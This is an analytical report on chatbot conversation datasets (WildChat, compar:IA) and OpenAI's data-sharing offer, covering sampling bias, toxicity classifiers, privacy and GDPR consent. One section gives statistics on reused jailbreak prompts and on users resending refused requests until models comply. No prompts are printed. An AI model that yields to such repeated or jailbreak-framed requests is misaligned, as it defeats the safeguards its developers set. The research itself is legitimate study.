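WildChat is good evidence that a kind of use exists, even without a representative sample. For example, it shows that some people restart a story thousands of times, which a company's summary statistics might never have revealed. The collection also covers a wide range of requests. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of a model on the opening prompts of different datasets and tested how well each copy predicted the other datasets' prompts. The copy trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT's prompts better than any except the one trained on ShareGPT itself. WildChat therefore includes common requests, even if their proportions are unusual.

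Findings about how individuals behave over time can also be reliable if they are checked against other data. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) tracks what 7,955 users from the first release asked for, and how they phrased it, across about 140,000 conversations. Users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two for every three conversations, but settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

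Zhu and colleagues included only people with at least four conversations, so their results leave out the many who came once or twice. But Hicke and Tomlinson measured other habits among Copilot users and also found that individuals changed little. One difference is that Copilot users narrowed their range of topics and purposes over time, while all but the most active WildChat users widened theirs. A claim about how people explore a chatbot should therefore not rest on WildChat alone.

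WildChat can also be useful for training chatbots, even though its users are unrepresentative. Suh, Raj and colleagues fine-tuned a model on filtered WildChat messages to write like a user, then trained a small chatbot in conversations with it. In a test with 283 people, participants preferred this chatbot to the untrained version 58% of the time. A chatbot trained with an ordinary language model playing the user was preferred only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

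WildChat is a poor basis for estimating how many people do something. Counting each user once corrects for the heavy users, but not for the absence of people who never used it, such as those who would have asked about holidays. Trends can mislead too. The share of WildChat requests for generated text rose from 23% to 55% over the period that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their habits. In Copilot, where they could check, such shifts came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. In the newest release, the programs make any count of conversations or addresses after September 2024 almost useless without heavy filtering.

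Simulated users trained on WildChat are also unreliable for measuring how often a chatbot succeeds. In Suh and Chang's test with 100 maths problems, the same chatbot solved 9.6% of them with simulated users trained on the first WildChat release, 16.2% with those trained on the newest release and 26.8% with those trained on *ShareChat*.

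## WildChat: sexual, abusive and rule-breaking content

In the million-conversation release of WildChat, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues report that 88.5% of the user messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool fell into its sexual category. The rest were flagged only for other categories, such as harassment, hate or violence.

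OpenAI's tool flagged a larger share of messages in WildChat than in other collections:

| Collection | Source of the conversations | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | free chat pages, no account | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | free website, no account | 3.08% |
| *ShareChat* | links that people had shared | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | links that people had shared | 0.16% |

The LMSYS figure comes from only 1,000 examples. Chance could move it by about a percentage point in either direction, so WildChat's rate is higher but perhaps not twice as high. The gap between WildChat and *ShareChat* is more certain because it appears with both tools. At the same threshold, Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages in *ShareChat* and 8.12% in WildChat. ShareGPT's figure is tiny partly because it includes only conversations people were willing to publish, and some copies had also been filtered.

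### Most flagged conversations were fiction

In the English part of the first release, 94,870 conversations are labeled toxic. Gupta and colleagues count 67,744 of these (71%) as requests for fiction. The label appears on 35% of fiction conversations and 7% of the rest.

Some of the flagged fiction is not erotica. The model that sorted the conversations classified 52,231 of the fiction requests as sexually explicit, so at least 15,500 of the flagged ones were not classified that way. The model probably missed some explicit requests, since it found only 69% of the explicit conversations in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. But a classifier can also flag a murder scene or a villain's threats, because it scores the words whether or not anyone is in danger.

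The classifiers also miss some sexual writing. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* studied story requests in the newest release, and its percentages imply that about a fifth of the sexually explicit ones have no toxic label.

### Who could be harmed

Much of what the classifiers flagged in WildChat may be explicit but not obviously harmful, such as a love scene between invented adults written for an adult user. A company may not want its chatbot to write such scenes, but many novels in public libraries contain them.

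Users themselves may come to some harm. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examines accounts by people who felt hooked on chatbots, some of them on sexual role-play. They could get exactly the scene they wanted, easily and as often as they liked. People also used chatbots to explore sexual interests they were afraid to reveal to another person, which may be a relief as well as a risk. These accounts cannot show how common compulsive use is. The most prolific fiction writer in WildChat restarted one story thousands of times, which looks compulsive. Gupta and colleagues call this user an outlier and are not certain of the reason, but they suggest that people who repeat stories enjoy doing so.

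The text can harm other people when it is about them or meant for them. An explicit story about a real colleague could harm that person, unlike one about a video game character, especially once it is in a public dataset. An insult typed at a chatbot hurts no one, but an insulting message that the chatbot drafts for the user to send to an ex-girlfriend might. The toxic label does not distinguish between these cases.

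The toxicity label is also unreliable for identifying dangerous requests, which may be politely worded. Counting them requires a classifier designed for that purpose, like the one used for *sharetrawl*, which put 326 of about 244,000 conversations in a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. WildChat's toxicity rate does not measure the share of users who were planning something dangerous.

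### Jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts

People mostly copied jailbreak prompts rather than writing their own. Zhao and colleagues found the most common one 3,903 times, from 211 addresses, or about 18 times per address. If a chatbot doesn't remember earlier conversations, users have to enter the prompt again in each new one, so one user can account for many copies. Use may also have been very uneven, with the prompt coming once or twice from most addresses and hundreds of times from a few.

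The same text from so many IP addresses suggests a common source, such as a web forum, although one person with a VPN could account for several addresses. The 3,903 uses are therefore not a count of people trying to get around the rules.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* grouped story requests that were revisions of one another and traced the order in which users had written them. When a group contained a jailbreak prompt, the prompt was in the first version 83% of the time, so users generally began with one instead of adding it after a refusal.

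The researchers then used a program called WildGuard to detect refusals. The models refused about 23% of explicit story requests and 1.9% of the others. When the models refused a sensitive request, users sent the same text again within two hours 17% of the time, compared with 8% when the models answered. The models answered about 36% of the repeated requests they had first refused.

Repeated revisions of the same request inflate the counts. In 94% of cases, a revised story request came in a different conversation from the version it was based on. Someone who spends an evening adjusting one erotic scene may therefore leave 20 flagged conversations, rather than the one that would result from making the same changes within a single conversation.

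### Fewer toxic replies after June 2023

In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of users' messages. This can happen when a user supplies a fairly innocent opening and the model writes the explicit part. After June the share of toxic replies fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's model update on 27 June.

The explanation is plausible, since a model that refuses more often produces fewer explicit replies. But the researchers suspended their GPT-4 page in July for lack of money, so the mix of models and perhaps of users changed at almost the same time. Users' requests also matter, since on all five platforms in *ShareChat*, conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic replies.

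Researchers could test the explanation by taking a repeated jailbreak prompt that people sent to GPT-3.5 both before and after 27 June and comparing the replies. Since the prompt and the model's name would be the same, a sudden rise in refusals would point to the update. If the model kept complying as before, a change in the users or their requests would be a more likely explanation.

### Why a third of the newest release carries a flag

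The newest release comes in a full version of 4,743,336 conversations and an open version without those flagged as toxic. According to *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, the filter removed 1,543,476 conversations, or 32.5%, and left 3,199,860. Subtracting the open version's counts from the full version's gives the share flagged for each model:

| Model | Conversations in the full version | Flagged |
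|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 853,691 | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 268,167 | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28,217 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 2,524,680 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 945,660 | 33% |
| o1-preview | 61,525 | 13% |
| o1-mini | 61,396 | 5% |

The newer toxicity figure, 32.5%, counts whole conversations, while the older one, 10.46%, counts user messages. The nearest equivalent for the first release is the 17% of English conversations labelled toxic, so the increase is about twofold rather than threefold.

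Even that increase does not seem to come from more sexual content. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* covers 2.56 million English prompts of at least 20 words from the full version. Of these, 33.7% carry the toxic label, but a language model classified only 8.5% as explicit, even with a definition that included fetishes and body humour. In the first release, Gupta and colleagues classed 10% of English conversations as explicit, using a model that missed far more such material in hand checks. The two studies counted different units, but neither suggests that explicit requests became twice as common.

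Story requests do not account for the increase either. They make up only 22% of the prompts labelled toxic in the newer study, though its definition of a story was narrower than Gupta and colleagues' and left out most role-play. Together, the study's percentages imply that roughly 600,000 of the prompts labelled toxic were neither explicit nor requests for stories. Nobody has published a breakdown of these, but some may be harmless messages from conversations in which something else set off a classifier, and others may contain swearing, threats or insults.

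Programs may well have distorted the one-third figure. If the fixed part of an automated request contains a phrase that scores just above Detoxify's threshold, all 50,000 copies are flagged. The figure would then reflect one developer's choice of words more than what people want from chatbots. A program can also lower the rate by sending thousands of recipes for translation.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that such templates account for 39% of the conversations without a flag. They used only the open version, and no comparable figure exists for flagged conversations. Someone with access to the full version could resolve much of this by counting each template once and calculating the flagged share for each month.

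Longer messages may also have raised the rate, because they contain more text that a classifier could flag as toxic. User messages in the open version average almost 2,000 tokens, according to *ShareChat*, compared with 206 in an early version of WildChat.

### Deleting some conversations and restricting others

The newest collection originally held 4,804,190 conversations. Before releasing it in August 2025, Deng deleted 60,854 that OpenAI's tool had flagged as sexual content involving minors. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* stresses that he removed them even from the full version, which otherwise keeps toxic material.

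The deleted conversations made up 1.3% of the collection. This figure doesn't show how many people wrote them, because users and programs often repeat themselves, or how many were flagged correctly. A classifier might wrongly flag a story about teenagers on a date, or a message from someone seeking help after being abused as a child.

Deleting everything in the category was still the sensible choice. Researchers lose one record among millions when a conversation is wrongly deleted, whereas a wrongly kept one could expose a real child or put illegal material on the computers of everyone who downloads the dataset. Checking by hand would have required people to read all 60,854 conversations. However, researchers can no longer use the deleted conversations to study how often the models complied or how well the classifier worked.

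It may not have removed everything of this kind, given how much other sexual material the classifiers missed. Copies of earlier releases may also contain conversations that he would now delete.

The rest of the flagged material is in the full version, which is gated, while anyone can download the open version. Applicants for the full version must share their contact information and explain in detail why they need toxic data. Deng warns that he will not approve requests that give vague reasons such as "for research purposes".

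The gate does not separate explicit from harmless text very well. In the study of English prompts, 3.3% of those without the toxic label were explicit, so anyone can read about 56,000 explicit prompts. Only about a fifth of the prompts behind the gate were explicit.

The open version also gives researchers a distorted picture of how people used the service. In the first release, fiction was almost five times as likely as other conversations to be labelled toxic, so filtering out flagged conversations removes a disproportionate amount of fiction. Hicke and Tomlinson found far more creative writing in the open version than among Copilot users, and the gap would probably have been wider if the flagged conversations had been included.

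### Why WildChat attracted so much of it

Ai2 suggests that because WildChat is anonymous, people may have conversations there that they would avoid on a website that required them to register. A related explanation is that users had no account to lose. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules, but WildChat sent every request with the researchers' API key, so any penalty would have fallen on the researchers.

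One explanation involves embarrassment and the other fear of a ban. The logs cannot separate the two, because every user was anonymous and had no account. An experiment could separate them, for example by giving some users accounts under invented names, so that they remained anonymous but could lose their accounts.

The comparison with LMSYS-Chat-1M shows that neither motive is enough on its own. Its users had no accounts either, and they could choose models that were more willing than OpenAI's to write sexual text, yet OpenAI's tool flagged about half as many of their messages. LMSYS may have discouraged them with its rules, since a later copy of its terms bans sexual use. WildChat's agreement dealt only with data. LMSYS may also have filtered some messages. Many of its visitors also came to compare models, whereas WildChat offered little besides chat.

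Links on Reddit could have brought in people already looking for a place to write erotica. The identical jailbreak prompts from 211 addresses fit this idea, because communities that share such prompts may also share links. Researchers could test it by checking whether new addresses with sexual requests appeared in the days after each post, though they would still have to guess which visitors had followed the link.

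About 200 heavy users wrote at least 30% of all the English conversations flagged as toxic in the first release. They wrote more than 80% of the English fiction conversations, and everyone else wrote fewer than 39,100. Even if all of those had been flagged, the heavy users must have written at least 28,600 of the 67,744 flagged fiction conversations. If their stories were flagged as often as other people's, they wrote about 57% of all flagged English conversations.

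Explicit stories seem to encourage this kind of repetition. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* compared groups of revised requests from people who had written both explicit and other stories. The explicit groups were 1.78 times as large on average. Among groups with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large, so refusals were not the main reason.

These figures cannot show whether heavy users explain the gap between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was published without user IDs. For WildChat alone, researchers could recalculate the toxicity rate using one conversation from each user, as Gupta and colleagues did for the share of fiction. If the toxicity rate fell as steeply, it would mean most of WildChat's users behaved much like anyone else.

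Lenient early models may have contributed to the flagged content in the spring of 2023, when the chatbot was producing many toxic replies. They cannot explain the pattern in the newest release, where GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini have much higher shares of flagged content than GPT-3.5. This difference doesn't prove that the later models were more lenient, because a user's message can be flagged even if the model refuses.

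### Whether to keep and publish the material

Researchers need real examples of toxic conversations to build tools that detect abuse. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) describes a test for such tools that uses conversations with the Vicuna chatbot. Four researchers labelled the conversations by hand. Zheng and colleagues used flagged conversations to train a filter and build a safety test.

The maintainers of *sharetrawl* criticise even WildChat's full version for removing harmful text, which they say makes it hard to test monitoring software on realistic conversations. But they exclude child-safety material themselves and withhold any conversation that their automatic check has not cleared, so their objection is better understood as a disagreement about which material to remove.

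Publishing jailbreak prompts probably adds little danger when people at hundreds of IP addresses have already used them. Companies can use old prompts to find weaknesses to fix, and many of the prompts won't work on newer models. Publishing a prompt that only one person has discovered calls for more caution.

The material is also hard on the people who read it. While working on *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, the research team repeatedly discussed the toxic content its members were labelling, and kept the more disturbing examples out of the paper.

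The main danger to users is that someone will connect a sexual conversation to a real person. This could happen because the technical details published with the text can link an erotic story to the same user's ordinary conversations. Researchers who study repetition need some way to link conversations, but those who test a moderation tool generally need only the text. Deng could offer them a version of the flagged conversations without the technical details, which would serve most safety research about as well and do less damage if it leaked.

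## compar:IA: a French government service used in schools

Like WildChat, compar:IA lets people use commercial language models for free and without an account if they let others reuse what they type. But a government runs it, and many of its users are students using it with their teacher. The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened the service in October 2024. The developers started from LMSYS's published code and later rebuilt the system.

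In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe how the service works. A user ticks a box agreeing to the reuse of her data, then types whatever she likes. Two unnamed models answer side by side. She can continue the conversation, rate individual answers and vote for the model she prefers. After she gives feedback, she learns which models answered and roughly how much electricity their answers used.

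The project began with the question of how developers could get French training data without infringing copyright. French made up only 0.16% of the text Meta used to train Llama 2 and about 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. It offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary, and had received more than 300,000 visitors, some of whom may only have looked at the site. The vote total probably includes ratings of single answers. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports 149,209 votes and 92,841 such ratings in 410,016 conversations, using a release that runs to 18 May.

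The team later merged its datasets. The July release held 641,277 turns and about 208,000 votes and ratings, according to *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). By October, the French Ministry of Culture listed more than 675,000 pairs of answers and over 115 models.

### Dropping whole conversations

Before publication, the team uses a language model to flag conversations likely to contain personal or sensitive information. The team then leaves out the flagged conversations and their votes, which removes about 5% of the total. If that rate applied to the May release, the team held back about 22,000 conversations.

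WildChat's researchers masked individual words and kept the rest, which would leave most of the medical letter that the student pasted in for her essay readable. If compar:IA's model detects such a letter, none of it appears in the open data. Termignon and colleagues chose removal over masking because masking can miss details, distort the meaning or leave people identifiable.

Because of this protection, researchers lose a whole conversation over a single phone number. People who write job applications or ask about their own illness tend to include personal details, so the protection removes these conversations disproportionately. Termignon and colleagues already expect them to be underrepresented, because users know that their prompts may become public.

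A mistake by compar:IA's model also exposes more personal information. Masking software that misses the friend's name may still catch the doctor's phone number, but when the model wrongly passes a conversation, every detail in it is published.

The team has not published an error rate. Five percent looks low compared with WildChat, where Mireshghallah and colleagues found sensitive topics in almost 15% of a sample. But the two groups used different definitions, and many compar:IA users were doing school exercises. Someone could estimate the error rate by reading a few hundred published conversations and counting those that should have been dropped.

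The team also uploads the raw dataset, including the withheld conversations, to Hugging Face, where it is available only for research. Strangers could therefore still read the friend's letter, though fewer than if it had been released publicly.

The compar:IA team publishes a conversation either as the user typed it or not at all. The promise users see on the home page, of open publication "after anonymization", is less exact because it suggests that someone edits the text.

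The published conversations can also be linked to each other. Chen and colleagues found an anonymised visitor identifier in the data and used it to count people's earlier conversations, although Termignon and colleagues write that the service collects no identifiers except short-term session IDs. The visitor identifier apparently depends on a browser cookie, so pupils who take turns at a classroom computer may look like one person.

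Anyone who finds personal information that the model missed can report it through a public form, and the team removes the conversation by hand. This works better for the friend than WildChat's procedure, because he does not have to prove that he wrote anything. Termignon and colleagues do not describe a procedure for a user who simply changes her mind.

### An open licence with exceptions

The team publishes the data under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence, which mainly requires people to name the source. On the home page, the team tells users that companies and universities may train models on the datasets. This is more specific than the word "research" or LMSYS's short terms.

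The licence does not settle what developers may do with the answers. The terms of proprietary models, and of some open ones, allow others to analyse the models' answers but not to train on them. In a dataset listing, compar:IA (2026) warns only that "some model outputs are not reusable". A developer has to check each model's terms and may be able to use the users' questions but only some of the answers.

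By February 2026, 778 people had asked for access to the datasets on Hugging Face. Requiring people to ask did little to protect users, since anyone could download the same datasets from the government's data site without asking. The requests also gave the team addresses for a survey. Of the 25 people who replied, 17 were academics and five worked for companies. Eight said they used the data to train models.

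### How recruitment shaped the logs

The service is aimed at French speakers, and 89% of its prompts are in French, compared with 3.4% of the turns in WildChat. Another 8.6% of the service's prompts are in English. Danish ranks fourth, with 0.3%, probably because the team has started to extend the service to Denmark.

The largest topics are science and technology, with 17.7% of all topic labels, and education, with 14.3%. Termignon and colleagues suspect this is because the service is heavily used in schools and universities. The percentages understate how common the topics are, because most conversations seem to have more than one label. The team counted languages for some 400,000 prompts, and the science label occurs 145,357 times among them, so it may apply to about a third.

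The team recruited many users through workshops, talks and courses. More than 1,400 people registered for materials to run *Les Duels de l'IA*, a workshop in which groups discuss the models' answers. Conversations recorded in such workshops differ from those people have with a chatbot on their own. Users may type short questions to test the models, and Termignon and colleagues worry that the publicity encourages questions about French culture that people would not otherwise ask.

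Some prompts recur word for word. Chen and colleagues found many people asking for the capital of France, as well as repeated longer exercises, such as summarising a given text. Thirty pupils with the same worksheet would produce this pattern, but it also resembles the automated requests in WildChat.

Programs seem to be much rarer on compar:IA than on WildChat. Chen and colleagues classed 119 visitor identifiers as automated because each had started more than 20 conversations in one day. These identifiers accounted for 4% of conversations in the service's standard modes, while templates accounted for 39% of conversations in WildChat's open version. This may be because compar:IA gives two answers from models whose names are hidden, which is of little use to a developer who wants one answer from a known model.

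### What the votes measure

Users also give opinions, which depend on more than the quality of the text. In March 2026 the team began storing answers to save money. When someone repeated a recent question, the system randomly chose whether to replay a stored answer from the same model or generate a new one.

The replay was meant to look like normal typing, but a programming error usually made the text appear almost at once. Chen and colleagues used this accident as an experiment, comparing votes on 265 texts that had been judged both as fresh answers and as replays. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they were replayed. Voters also rated the replayed versions less complete and called them incorrect more often.

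The published data marks the replays, so researchers can exclude them. The effect of an answer's appearance is harder to remove from the votes as a whole. Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works on compar:IA, found that answers with more bold text won more often, even after allowing for length and other features. When they adjusted the ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. They do not claim that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, since a well-organised answer may be better.

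### No figures on harmful content

There appear to be no published figures on harmful content in compar:IA's logs. Termignon and colleagues give none, and their list of the 15 largest topics has no category for sexual or violent material.

The dataset may well contain such material. According to its listing, the team does not filter out toxic content, because safety researchers need it. Having a teacher in the room discourages students from writing erotica, but some teenagers enjoy provoking a chatbot. Anyone could run OpenAI's moderation tool on the open data and compare the share of flagged user messages with WildChat's 6.05%.

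### Whether free access is a payment

Termignon and colleagues stress that users receive no money, rankings or badges, which they take as a sign that people participate spontaneously. But they also list free access to many models as a benefit for users. Users must tick the box to reach those models, so compar:IA does exchange access for logs, even if few people use it to save money.

The access is probably worth less to users than WildChat's was. WildChat offered a model that people otherwise had to pay for, whereas compar:IA's users could get a good chatbot free elsewhere. Someone trying to avoid a subscription would probably ask several questions in a row, but Chen and colleagues found a second question in only 22% of conversations. Users seem more likely to come out of curiosity, for a lesson or to help the French language. The home page appeals to public spirit with a vote counter and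 a target of 300,000.

Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and two French cloud companies, Scaleway and OVH, supplied free computing at first. The project now uses public money to pay model providers by the token, and AI companies can download the resulting dataset for free.

### Consent as the price of a service

Even if users think the trade is fair, ticking a box may not count as consent under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without being disadvantaged. According to the law's preamble, public authorities should generally not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power.

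Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a service is conditional on consent to data processing that it does not need. compar:IA must send a prompt to the models to get an answer, but it does not need to publish the conversation. This makes it harder to argue that ticking the box is free consent, although Article 7(4) does not ban such conditions outright.

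The ministry could reply that collecting French conversations is the purpose of the service. This is a reasonable defence of the project but a weaker legal argument, because regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly. The availability of other chatbots does not help the ministry's case much either. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the argument that consent is freely given if another provider offers a similar service.

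In April 2024 the Board issued an opinion on "consent or pay", where people must either accept tracking for advertising or pay a fee. It concluded that large online platforms in most cases will not obtain valid consent if they offer only these two options, and urged them to consider a free version without tracking-based advertising. The opinion does not cover compar:IA, which carries no advertising and charges no fee, but by analogy the ministry could offer a free chat that it does not publish.

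A public body may not need consent to process personal data, because a public-interest mission can also justify the processing, as Maurel (2025) points out in training slides on AI and data protection. The GDPR requires the mission to have a basis in law and the processing to be necessary for it, and it lets people object on grounds relating to their own situation. The Ministry of Culture has a plausible case, since supporting the French language is part of its work, but it would still have to explain why it needs to publish whole conversations.

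Termignon and colleagues mention a "consent checkbox" but do not name the legal basis. If the ministry relies on its public mission, the checkbox mainly informs people. If it relies on consent, it must also let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A form for reporting the filter's mistakes hardly meets that requirement.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One clause would confirm that organisations may rely on their "legitimate interests" when they process personal data to develop AI. Even if adopted as drafted, the clause would do little for compar:IA, because public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks. It could matter more to companies that train models on the logs. The proposal did not rewrite Article 7(4).

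### Can a pupil refuse?

Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through Pix, a public platform that teaches and certifies digital skills. They write that Pix had built the service into its AI curriculum.

Pix's documents do not confirm this. Pix (2026) announced that over 1.5 million pupils a year would take its new AI courses, but did not mention compar:IA. Its guide for teachers, *L'essentiel sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), lists nine modules and does not mention compar:IA either. Each pupil takes about five modules, depending on a test, so many pupils would miss compar:IA even if one module leads to it.

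The logs show no sign of a million new users by October. But schools are introducing the courses gradually, and they become compulsory in September 2026, according to Académie d'Amiens (2026), a regional education authority. The number of pupils who have used compar:IA through Pix is therefore unknown.

The courses are compulsory for pupils in *quatrième*, who are mostly 13 or 14, and for those in *seconde* and the first year of a vocational certificate, who are mostly 15 or older. Pupils take them in class under an adult's supervision, according to Académie d'Orléans-Tours' *Déploiement de Pix IA* (2026). An adult at home who doesn't want to tick the box can close the page, but a pupil whose lesson includes compar:IA would have to give up the exercise in front of the teacher, unless the teacher has prepared another one.

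Instructions for using the service present the box as a formality. Cnam's *Compar:IA pour discuter avec deux modèles d'IA et croiser leurs réponses* (2025), a guide from a French institution for adult education, lists ticking it as the second step, after opening the site and before starting to chat. Académie de Paris' *Compar:IA*, a sheet for teachers, recommends the service for all audiences. It says that users must accept the terms and should not enter personal data, but it does not mention that the ministry publishes the conversations.

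Under the education ministry's 2025 framework, quoted by Académie de Clermont-Ferrand (2025), pupils must not have to create personal accounts on public AI services. compar:IA meets this condition, so a rule meant to protect pupils may steer teachers towards a service that publishes its users' conversations, which many chatbots that require accounts do not do.

Most pupils in *quatrième* are too young to consent alone to an online service's use of their data. The GDPR sets the age for this at 16 but lets countries lower it to 13, and France chose 15. Below that age, the child and a parent must consent together. compar:IA does not ask for users' ages, so it cannot tell which users are under 15.

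Whether the age rule covers compar:IA is debatable, because the rule applies to online services of a kind normally provided for payment. The rule also matters only if the ministry relies on consent. But schools already know the threshold. In a leaflet, Académie de Lyon (2021) tells teachers to obtain written consent "if necessary" from parents, or from pupils over 15.

Many prompts, such as a question about the capital of France, reveal nothing about the pupil. The risk is that a pupil will ask about her parents' divorce while the teacher is helping someone else. A teacher can avoid most of this risk by ticking the box herself, typing the class's questions on a shared screen and letting everyone discuss the answers. The ministry could also give schools a version that saves nothing. The ministry would lose part of its largest source of conversations, but pupils could take the lesson without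 contributing to the dataset.

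## OpenAI's free daily tokens for shared traffic

OpenAI gives free daily tokens to some of the organisations that connect their own software to its models through the API, if the owner of the organisation's account lets OpenAI use the resulting traffic. These organisations range from lone programmers to companies with many customers. One person can therefore agree for many, as a teacher does for a whole class by ticking compar:IA's box on a shared screen. OpenAI does not publish the logs.

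The owner gives permission on a settings page for all or some of the organisation's projects. OpenAI may then use those projects' inputs and outputs. An input is everything the software sends to the model, so it can include the developer's instructions, earlier messages and attached documents as well as the customer's latest question.

### From a temporary offer to an open-ended one

OpenAI started the programme in December 2024 and planned to end it on 28 February 2025. It first postponed the end to 30 April, then extended the programme again without setting a new date. In *Good News! Extended*, OpenAI promised 30 days' notice before ending it.

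The quotas have stayed the same since then. An organisation gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. For organisations in the two lowest of five usage tiers, the limits are 250,000 and 2.5 million. The tier determines how much traffic a customer may send per minute, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that a customer's tier rises automatically with use and spending. The offer's page still used the old tier numbers in September 2026, but by December OpenAI's *Compare models* listed tiers under new names, such as Build and Grow.

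OpenAI has kept adding models to the offer. The early list included GPT-4o and o1, and in June 2026 it included models up to GPT-5.5. By September, the larger group included GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller group included GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but neither included a GPT-6 model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Developers had noticed that the GPT-5.6 models were free before the models appeared on their settings page. In *Are GPT 5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna enrolled for complimentary daily tokens?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer pointed out that each API reply includes the name of the payer, which was OpenAI.

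OpenAI does not explain how it chooses eligible organisations. In another forum thread, *Free tokens by helping improve OpenAI models*, a developer in the third tier with almost $100 in credit had not received an offer, but a friend with a newer account and less credit had. An experienced forum member guessed that OpenAI selected organisations whose past traffic looked useful for training. OpenAI's staff did not confirm this and said only that they hoped to widen access.

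An organisation without the offer can still turn on sharing, but it gets no free tokens. Even an eligible organisation must keep a positive balance, so it must already have paid OpenAI something. The free tokens do not cover fine-tuned models or tool use.

### What a day's tokens are worth

The value depends on the model and on how much of the traffic is input, which costs less than output. The three-turn conversation of roughly average WildChat size used earlier takes 3,120 input tokens and 1,320 output tokens, or 4,440 in all. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20. At those prices, the quotas are worth the following:

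| Model and tier | Free tokens a day | Conversations | Value at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tiers 3 to 5 | 1 million | 225 | $8.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tiers 1 and 2 | 250,000 | 56 | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tiers 3 to 5 | 10 million | 2,252 | $4.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tiers 1 and 2 | 2.5 million | 563 | $1.24 |

An organisation in the higher tiers that used up both quotas every day would save about $13.70 a day, or $5,000 a year. One in the lower tiers would save about $1,250 a year. These savings are useful to a student or a small start-up but would hardly justify the cost of a legal review at a large company.

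The Sol price was a promotion that OpenAI said would run until 30 November 2026. The forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less* gives the earlier price as $5 and $30. At that price, the million tokens would be worth $12.42. In late November OpenAI sold a newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, for half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer who declined the free tokens could buy it quite cheaply.

If a request would push an organisation's total for the day over the limit, OpenAI charges for the whole request. The total resets at midnight UTC. In OpenAI's example, an organisation has used 975,000 of its million free tokens when it sends a request of 30,000. It pays for all 30,000, although 25,000 free tokens remain. With the mix of input and output above, that costs about 26 cents on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 4 cents if OpenAI charged only for the 5,000 tokens over the limit.

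Another example on the same page is misleading. In it, an organisation uses 750,000 tokens on one large model, then 500,000 on another, and pays for 250,000. That is roughly right if the second batch is many small requests. If it is five requests of 100,000 tokens each, only the first two fit within the quota, and the organisation pays for the remaining 300,000 tokens.

Some developers have complained about unexpected charges. In early 2025, one reported a bill of about $20 for 660,000 tokens on o1 that should have been within the quota. In *Complimentary tokens*, a developer disputed charges for a smaller model in March 2026, and OpenAI's support team replied that the developer's organisation had exceeded its daily limit. It is unclear from the forum posts who was right, but an organisation that relies on the offer needs to watch its usage page.

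### The owner's consent

The consent of an organisation's owner meets the four tests fairly well. The offer's page describes the exchange in ordinary language, and sharing is off until the owner turns it on. An owner who refuses loses the free tokens but can still use the same models at the normal price.

The request is less specific about how OpenAI will use the data. OpenAI says that shared data helps it identify usage patterns, measure the quality of its models, and plan future evaluation and training, which covers most of what a model developer could want to do with text. OpenAI also promises to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets before using them. That promise does not cover the traffic it studies for usage patterns, and a dataset with less personal information could still include the sort of details that WildChat's masking software missed.

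The owner can opt out at any time, but the page does not say whether OpenAI then deletes the traffic it has already collected.

### The customer's consent

An organisation that shares data confirms that it has the "appropriate permissions" for OpenAI to process and use it. This is simple if the traffic consists of a programmer's own experiments, but much harder if the organisation runs an app and the messages come from its customers.

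Suppose the student writes her essay with a homework app that runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the app's owner has accepted OpenAI's offer. If the student pastes in her friend's medical letter, the app sends it to OpenAI, which may use it for training.

Whether the student was informed depends on the app's maker. OpenAI requires the maker to have permission but does not specify how to get it. The maker might show a clear notice, put a sentence about "service providers" deep in a privacy policy, or forget to tell anyone. The student could refuse by choosing another app, but only if she knew about the sharing. In Europe, her consent might not count as freely given if the maker made sharing a condition of using the app.

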